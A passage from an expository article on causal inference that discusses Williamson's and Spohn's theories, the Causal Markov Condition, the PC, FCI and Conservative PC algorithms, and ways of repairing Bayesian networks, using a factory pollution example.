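In his 2005 book, Williamson also proposes an epistemic theory of causality, on which causal relationships are a mental device for reasoning about the world rather than physical relations in it. The default rule can be derived without this theory, because the derivation requires only that a person knows the causal graph, whatever causation is. But the two ideas fit together, since they treat both probability and causation as matters of rational belief.

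*Calibration for Epistemic Causality* (Williamson 2019) gives a later version, in which believing that smoking causes cancer means being disposed to make certain predictions, give certain explanations and try certain ways of controlling outcomes. The causal facts are the causal beliefs that would be rational for someone with ideal evidence, which includes every particular event in the history of the universe. Causation is not a matter of opinion on this view, because a person's causal beliefs can differ from those that ideal evidence would support.

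The 2005 theory represented a person's causal beliefs by a single graph. Williamson now prefers a set of graphs, because it is implausible that anyone's beliefs should settle every causal question. A person should fully commit only to the causal relationships the evidence has established, and rule out only those the evidence has excluded.

The theory seems circular because it requires people to fit their causal beliefs to evidence about the causal facts, and then defines those facts in terms of causal beliefs. Williamson answers that scientific methodology gives an independent account of how to get from evidence to causal claims. This answer helps only if one can justify the methods without assuming what causation is, but a randomized trial, for instance, seems to be a good method because of what it reveals about causes.

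Sungho Choi raised a different worry in his 2006 review of the book in *Mind*. Williamson's theory implies that nothing causes anything in a world where causal beliefs would never help anyone draw useful inferences, yet such a world could still contain physical mechanisms that explain events. Williamson replies that its inhabitants would probably never develop a concept of cause, which he takes as evidence for his theory. But people can lack a concept of something that exists around them, as they did of radioactivity before 1896, so his reply does not fully answer Choi's worry.

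Choi also asked why we should think people have a concept of cause because it is convenient, and not because they experience physical causes. Williamson points to the failure of physical theories of causation and suggests that psychology could provide further evidence. It would support his view if children learn about causes mainly by intervening to get what they want, but if they learn passively, as they learn to perceive things, that would support the idea that they experience physical mechanisms. Even finding that children learn mainly by intervening would be weak evidence, since they could also use interventions to discover relations that exist independently of them.

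Kevin Korb, who works on Bayesian networks, reviewed the book in 2007. He thought its greatest merit was that it was provocative, because the problems it is meant to resolve are so contentious.

### Spohn's alternative

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also starts from degrees of belief but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the condition's status. His *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence* uses networks to define causal dependence. Within a given set of variables, the direct causes of X are the members of the smallest set of earlier variables that screens off X from all the other earlier ones. This definition guarantees that the graph of direct causes satisfies the Causal Markov Condition.

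The definition makes causation depend on which variables a person considers and on what she believes. Adding a variable can make a causal dependence appear or disappear. Spohn removes both kinds of relativity by referring to a single network that contains every variable needed to describe reality, with the probabilities a fully informed person would assign. He admits this network is ill-defined and speculative but thinks philosophers cannot avoid referring to it.

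Spohn's main argument concerns how Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines handle counterexamples. Whenever a causal graph violates the condition, they look for a more detailed graph that satisfies it, and Spohn finds the results convincing in the cases they discuss. But if causation were something separate from these networks, he argues, it would be incredible that suitable details turned up every time. Deterministic causation might explain this, but Spohn doubts that anyone has a workable theory of it that doesn't raise the same problems. He concludes that the structure of sufficiently detailed networks is what we *mean* by causal dependence.

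The argument works only if suitable details always exist. Spohn sets aside quantum entanglement as a strange exception, and extra detail helps in the cases of Salmon's that he mentions. Beckers's dial is harder for him because no realistic extra variable restores screening off. He could reply that the all-embracing network would describe the dial by its exact position, but he would then need a reason to exclude the coarser variable, which also seems to be a cause.

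Williamson treats a failure of screening off as information to add to the model, while Spohn takes it to show that the model is not yet detailed enough to reveal the causes. The difference matters most for Cartwright's factory. Suppose that the chemical always appears a moment before the pollutant and that no further detail screens them off from each other. Spohn's definition would then make the chemical a cause of the pollutant, even though filling the chemical's tank by hand would produce no pollution. Williamson can keep the original causal graph and add the dependence as a constraint. Spohn acknowledges that if such common causes were perfectly normal, and not just a strange exception in quantum physics, his thesis "would simply be wrong".

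## Causal inference when the condition can fail

Someone who assumes the Causal Markov Condition by default will sometimes find that it fails in a network they already use. How much they then have to change depends on what the network is for.

### Repairing the probabilities

Suppose a town council's network for Cartwright's factory has arrows from the factory to the chemical and to the pollutant, and the records show that the two substances always appear together. Adding an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant corrects every probability. On a working day, the network then gives the pollutant a probability of 1 if the chemical is present and 0 if it is absent, so the probability of both substances becomes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 instead of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

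An arrow from the pollutant to the chemical would fit the joint distribution equally well. Every joint distribution can be represented by some Bayesian network, so a failure of the condition makes the network's probability tables larger but never prevents anyone from computing probabilities.

### Why the same repair misleads about interventions

Suppose workers destroy the chemical as it enters its tank. To predict the result, the council deletes the arrow from the factory to the chemical, sets the chemical to "absent", and looks up the pollutant's probability on a working day without the chemical, which is 0. The repaired network predicts that destroying the chemical removes the pollutant, but the pollutant still appears on 80% of working days.

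| On a working day | Two arrows from the factory | With an added arrow from chemical to pollutant | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both substances appear | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| The pollutant appears, if the council finds the chemical | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| The pollutant appears, if workers destroy the chemical | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| The pollutant appears, if a tanker fills the chemical's tank | 80% | 100% | 80% |

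The original network correctly predicts what will happen if someone interferes with the chemical, but it incorrectly predicts what the council will see. This error can lead to a bad decision, because the council might start the factory hoping to get the chemical without the pollutant.

The network with the added arrow is wrong only about interventions on the chemical. It correctly predicts that closing the factory ends the pollution, and that filtering out the pollutant leaves the chemical as common as before. If the council had drawn the added arrow in the other direction, it would have expected a filter to eliminate the chemical too, and might have decided against installing one.

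More records of the factory's ordinary operation would not reveal the mistake, because the added arrow fits them perfectly. The council has to mark the arrow as non-causal and leave it out when predicting the effects of interfering with the chemical. It can calculate how often the pollutant appears on working days, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and then use that figure whatever anyone does to the chemical's tank.

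### The PC algorithm, step by step

In these examples the council knows the causal graph from the start. The PC algorithm has to find the graph from data, so it has no trusted arrows to go back to.

Mayo-Wilson's *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference* (2013) gives an example with four variables. A student's intelligence and work ethic are independent, and each influences both the student's school grades and standardized test score. With enough accurate data, the algorithm recovers this graph.

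1. **Join every pair of variables with a line.** Four variables need six lines.
2. **Remove the line between any two variables that are independent.** The algorithm first tests each pair without conditioning on anything, then given one other variable, then given two. It finds that intelligence and work ethic are independent straight away. Grades and test scores are correlated, and remain so given intelligence alone or work ethic alone, but they are independent given both. Four lines are left. For each line it removes, the algorithm records which variables it was conditioning on.
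3. **Look for colliders.** Intelligence and work ethic have no line between them, but lines join both to grades. The algorithm found them independent without conditioning on grades, so it makes grades a collider: intelligence → grades ← work ethic. By the same reasoning, test scores are a collider too. All four lines now have a direction.
4. **Work out any remaining directions.** Suppose the data also include scholarships, which depend only on grades. Intelligence and scholarships become independent given grades, so grades are not a collider between them. Since an arrow already runs from intelligence to grades, the remaining line must run from grades to scholarships.

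No other graph on the original four variables implies the same independences, so the algorithm needs no background knowledge here. Mayo-Wilson cites a theorem of Steinsky's that, as the number of variables grows, only about one causal graph in fourteen has this property. For the others, the algorithm leaves some lines without a direction.

Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, explain why each step works. The steps rely on different assumptions:

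| What the algorithm infers | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No test makes two variables independent, so a direct causal link joins them. | Causal Markov Condition and causal sufficiency | If there were no link, the parents of one of them would screen it off from the other. |
| Some test makes two variables independent, so no direct link joins them. | Faithfulness | A direct cause would leave a correlation in every test. |
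| Two unlinked variables are independent without conditioning on their shared neighbour, so the neighbour is a collider. | Faithfulness | Any other arrangement would leave them correlated. |

A non-causal dependence does its damage when the algorithm decides to keep a line.

### How one non-causal dependence produces a false arrow

On 80% of working days, the factory's process produces both the chemical and the pollutant. On half of all working days, chosen at random, a tanker also fills the chemical's tank. Each working day, a researcher records whether the tanker came, whether the chemical is in its tank, and whether the pollutant is in the other tank.

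The algorithm finds that the tanker's visits are independent of the pollutant and correctly removes the line between them. It also correctly keeps the line between the tanker and the chemical. Its only error is to keep the line between the chemical and the pollutant, which it does because the two are correlated whether or not it conditions on the tanker.

The algorithm then looks for colliders. The tanker and the pollutant are independent without conditioning on the chemical, so it concludes:

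tanker → chemical ← pollutant.

In the output graph, the pollutant causes the chemical. This graph predicts that filtering out the pollutant on days without a delivery will reduce the chemical's frequency from 80% to 0, but filtering would actually leave the frequency unchanged.

The algorithm infers the false arrow's direction from sound evidence, the tanker's independence of the pollutant. A larger sample would not correct the error, because the graph implies exactly the independences in the data. An ordinary common cause that was left unrecorded would mislead the algorithm in the same way.

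The result is stranger if the data also cover idle days and the variables are the factory, the chemical and the pollutant, without the tanker. The two substances always match, so given one of them, the state of the factory adds no information about the other. The algorithm therefore removes both of the factory's lines and leaves only the one between the chemical and the pollutant. This output implies that the factory is unrelated to its pollution. The error is at least easy to catch, because pollution is more common on working days in the data.

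### Methods that allow for hidden common causes

The FCI algorithm allows for latent common causes, so its output supports weaker causal conclusions when a correlation persists. Given the records of the tanker, the chemical and the pollutant, its output would rule out the chemical as a cause of the pollutant, but would not determine whether the pollutant causes the chemical or the two have a latent common cause.

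Extra data can settle this. Suppose that a lorry also brings waste to the pollutant's tank, on days chosen independently of the tanker's visits. The lorry's visits are correlated with the pollutant but not with the chemical, so the pollutant cannot be a cause of the chemical. FCI would then join the two substances with a two-headed arrow, which correctly implies that interfering with one tank does not affect the other. The PC algorithm does not use two-headed arrows. The tanker's visits would lead it to point the arrow at the chemical, and the lorry's visits would lead it to point the same arrow at the pollutant. Such a conflict is a useful warning that one of the algorithm's assumptions is false.

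FCI gives up causal sufficiency, but its usual justification still relies on the Causal Markov Condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we assume that the variables would satisfy the condition if the latent causes were added to the graph. The independences among the measured variables then follow from an extended version of d-separation, in which a two-headed arrow counts as pointing into the variables at both ends. If the factory's process is truly a matter of chance, there is no latent cause to add, so this justification does not explain why FCI gives the right answer about the tanks.

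Zhao (2025), in *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs*, surveys interpretations of graphs with both directed and bidirected arrows and finds that they generally disagree. People commonly treat such a graph as shorthand for a larger one with latent variables. Zhao argues that this view is mathematically unnecessary, relies on obscure assumptions about what exists, and discourages researchers from thinking about important features of the structure.

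Zhao prefers to treat the graph as a system of equations. Each variable is a function of its parents and an error term. A two-headed arrow means that two error terms may be correlated, and the modeler does not have to say why. The factory fits this description because its two error terms always match.

This interpretation suits someone who treats the condition as a default, because they can suspend it for one pair of variables and keep it for the rest. It still assumes that errors are independent wherever there is no two-headed arrow, so omitting an arrow by mistake is as harmful as before. It also does not cover the failure in a Bell test. A two-headed arrow between the results would give them correlated error terms, which would play the same part as the hidden variable λ, so the equations would still imply Bell's inequality.

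### Testing faithfulness does not test the condition

Faithfulness is the more controversial of the PC algorithm's two main assumptions, and Zhang and Spirtes show that part of it can be tested. In one of their examples, a dog bites the right hand of a right-handed terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb, so he presses the button with his left. The bite influences which hand he uses, and the explosion depends on whether he presses the button with either hand, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. The true graph is bite → hand → explosion.

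The PC algorithm finds that the bite and the explosion are independent, so it makes the hand a collider, which would mean that the explosion influences which hand the terrorist uses. But the bite and the explosion are also independent *given* the hand, which they should not be if the hand were a collider. No graph on these three variables implies both independences and no others, so if the Causal Markov Condition holds, faithfulness must fail.

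Zhang and Spirtes use this idea in a modified version of PC called Conservative PC. To decide whether the middle variable of a triple is a collider, the algorithm checks every set of neighbouring variables that makes the outer two independent. It marks the middle variable as a collider if none of these sets contains it, and as a non-collider if all of them do. If only some do, as in the terrorist example, it leaves the triple undecided and continues with the rest of the graph. In simulations by Joseph Ramsey and colleagues, Conservative PC took hardly any longer than ordinary PC and was more accurate on samples of moderate size, even when faithfulness held. The accuracy improves because the extra checks often detect the contradictions that arise when a very weak correlation looks like independence in a limited sample.

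Some failures of faithfulness remain undetectable. Suppose that in Hesslow's example, the contraceptive pill's direct effect on thrombosis and its effect through pregnancy cancel exactly. If the data cover only the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, they fit the graph pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, and the algorithm would conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Zhang and Spirtes prove that undetectable failures always involve three variables that are all directly linked, as these are, assuming that the condition holds and that no arrow could be removed from the true graph without violating it. Measuring an intermediate variable can help. If pregnancy causes thrombosis by slowing blood flow, adding blood flow to the data makes the cancellation detectable.

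None of this tests the Causal Markov Condition, because the reasoning assumes it. A contradictory set of independences shows that the condition and faithfulness cannot both hold, and only someone who already accepts the condition can conclude that faithfulness is the one that fails. Zhang and Spirtes acknowledge this and compare it to the physicist Pierre Duhem's problem that experiments test hypotheses only in groups. They reply that nobody can test or discover anything without making some assumptions.

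Passing the test is not evidence that the condition holds, either. The records of the tanker, the chemical and the pollutant contain no contradiction, so Conservative PC would return the same false arrow as ordinary PC, without marking anything as undetermined.

### Treating the learned graph as a hypothesis

Williamson's discussion paper *Learning causal relationships* proposes a way to use such algorithms without believing that the condition always holds. The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should put forward causal hypotheses and then test their consequences. Algorithms such as PC instead infer causes directly from data. Williamson combines the two approaches by letting researchers use the default to produce a graph but requiring them to test the graph before they accept it.

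The test should use something other than the independences that produced the graph, since the algorithm chose the graph to fit them. An intervention is best. For example, the false graph predicts that on days without a delivery, filtering out the pollutant will leave no chemical. Running the filter on one such day has an 80% chance of producing the chemical and refuting the graph. Running it on two such days raises the chance to 96%.

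Williamson's own theory of causality does not provide a different way to find the causal graph. He says that his principle connecting causal beliefs with probabilities can be used to check whether a given graph is rational, but not to build one step by step. In practice, he would produce the graph with methods based on the Causal Markov Condition or with controlled experiments.

Researchers often can't intervene, but Mayo-Wilson lists other kinds of knowledge that help, including knowledge of timing and mechanisms. People usually start smoking before they develop lung cancer, and it is easy to see how tar in the lungs might cause cancer but hard to see how cancer could make people smoke.

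Timing helps less when the Causal Markov Condition is in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Pearl's theorem that the probabilities determine a single graph if the order of the variables is known, there are no latent common causes, and every combination of values is possible. The theorem assumes the Causal Markov Condition, though not full faithfulness. Suppose the chemical always reaches its tank a minute before the pollutant reaches the other, and in rare cases a leak leaves one tank empty. A researcher who relied on the theorem would conclude that the chemical causes the pollutant.

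When a graph fails its test, researchers can first look for a wrong arrow, a missing cause or a badly chosen variable. If they find no evidence for any of these, then on the default view they can accept that a common cause does not screen off its effects from each other.

### Ways to repair a network

The right repair depends on why the condition failed and on what the network is for:

| Repair | What it preserves | When it is legitimate |
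|---|---|---|
| Drop a variable | The condition for the remaining variables | The variable adds little information and is not a common cause of others. |
| Redefine a variable | The condition and the causal reading of the arrows | The new variable is more detailed or overlaps less with others, and researchers can measure it. |
| Add a measured variable | The condition and the causal reading | It removes the correlation in the data, and there is separate evidence that it is a common cause. |
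| Add a latent variable | The condition for the enlarged set | There is some reason to expect a common cause apart from the correlation itself. |
| Add an ordinary arrow | The probabilities | The network is only for computing probabilities, or there is evidence that one variable affects the other. |
| Mark a non-causal link | The probabilities and the causal reading of the other arrows | Someone can identify the definition, law or shared process behind the dependence. |
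| Use a non-Markovian model | The causal reading of the arrows, without some of the independences | The dependence is well established but its source is unknown, and there is enough information to do without the condition. |

Dropping a variable worked for the endoscope network, but dropping a common cause would create a new correlation that the graph could not explain.

Redefining variables can make a network less useful. The council could merge the chemical and the pollutant into a single variable, "output", with the values "both" and "neither". The factory would then trivially satisfy the condition, but the network could no longer represent changes to just one of them, such as a tanker filling one tank or a filter emptying the other.

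A model with a latent variable and a model with a non-causal link can give the same probabilities and the same predictions about the two tanks, but they differ in what else they imply the council could do. If a faulty catalyst determines which days the process works, replacing it would yield both substances on every working day instead of 80% of them. If the process works by chance and always yields the two together, there is no such catalyst to replace. So a council that adds a latent variable to its model should be prepared to look for what it represents.

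A non-Markovian model, like the one Gillies and Sudbury use for heart disease, is the most cautious choice when nobody knows where a correlation comes from. But researchers then need more data or another assumption to replace each independence assumption they drop.

### What to check before reading arrows as causes

Before relying on a network to predict the effects of an action, a user should ask the following questions.

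1. **Are the variables distinct and detailed enough?** Variables that nobody could set separately, even in principle, do not belong in the same causal graph, and a cause recorded only as "high" or "low" may need finer categories.
2. **Where did the data come from?** The user should look for trends, mixed populations, selected samples and systems at equilibrium.
3. **Did the researchers measure the relevant variables together?** Mayo-Wilson shows that combining many small studies can leave open questions that one large study would answer. If no study of the students had measured all four variables at once, nobody could have found that grades and test scores are independent given both intelligence and work ethic. It would remain possible that grades directly affect test scores.
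4. **What is the evidence for each arrow?** An arrow from an experiment or a known mechanism deserves more trust than one that an algorithm inferred from a single collider. An arrow that someone added only to correct the probabilities should not be used to predict interventions at all.
5. **Does the arrow survive weaker assumptions?** One can run the same data through Conservative PC, and through an algorithm that allows for latent causes. The false arrow from the pollutant to the chemical passes the first of these checks, but under the second it becomes one possibility among others.
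6. **Has anyone changed the supposed cause and looked for the effect?** If not, a small trial is worth running before an expensive decision. The council could run a borrowed filter for two days before it rejected a permanent one for fear of losing the chemical.
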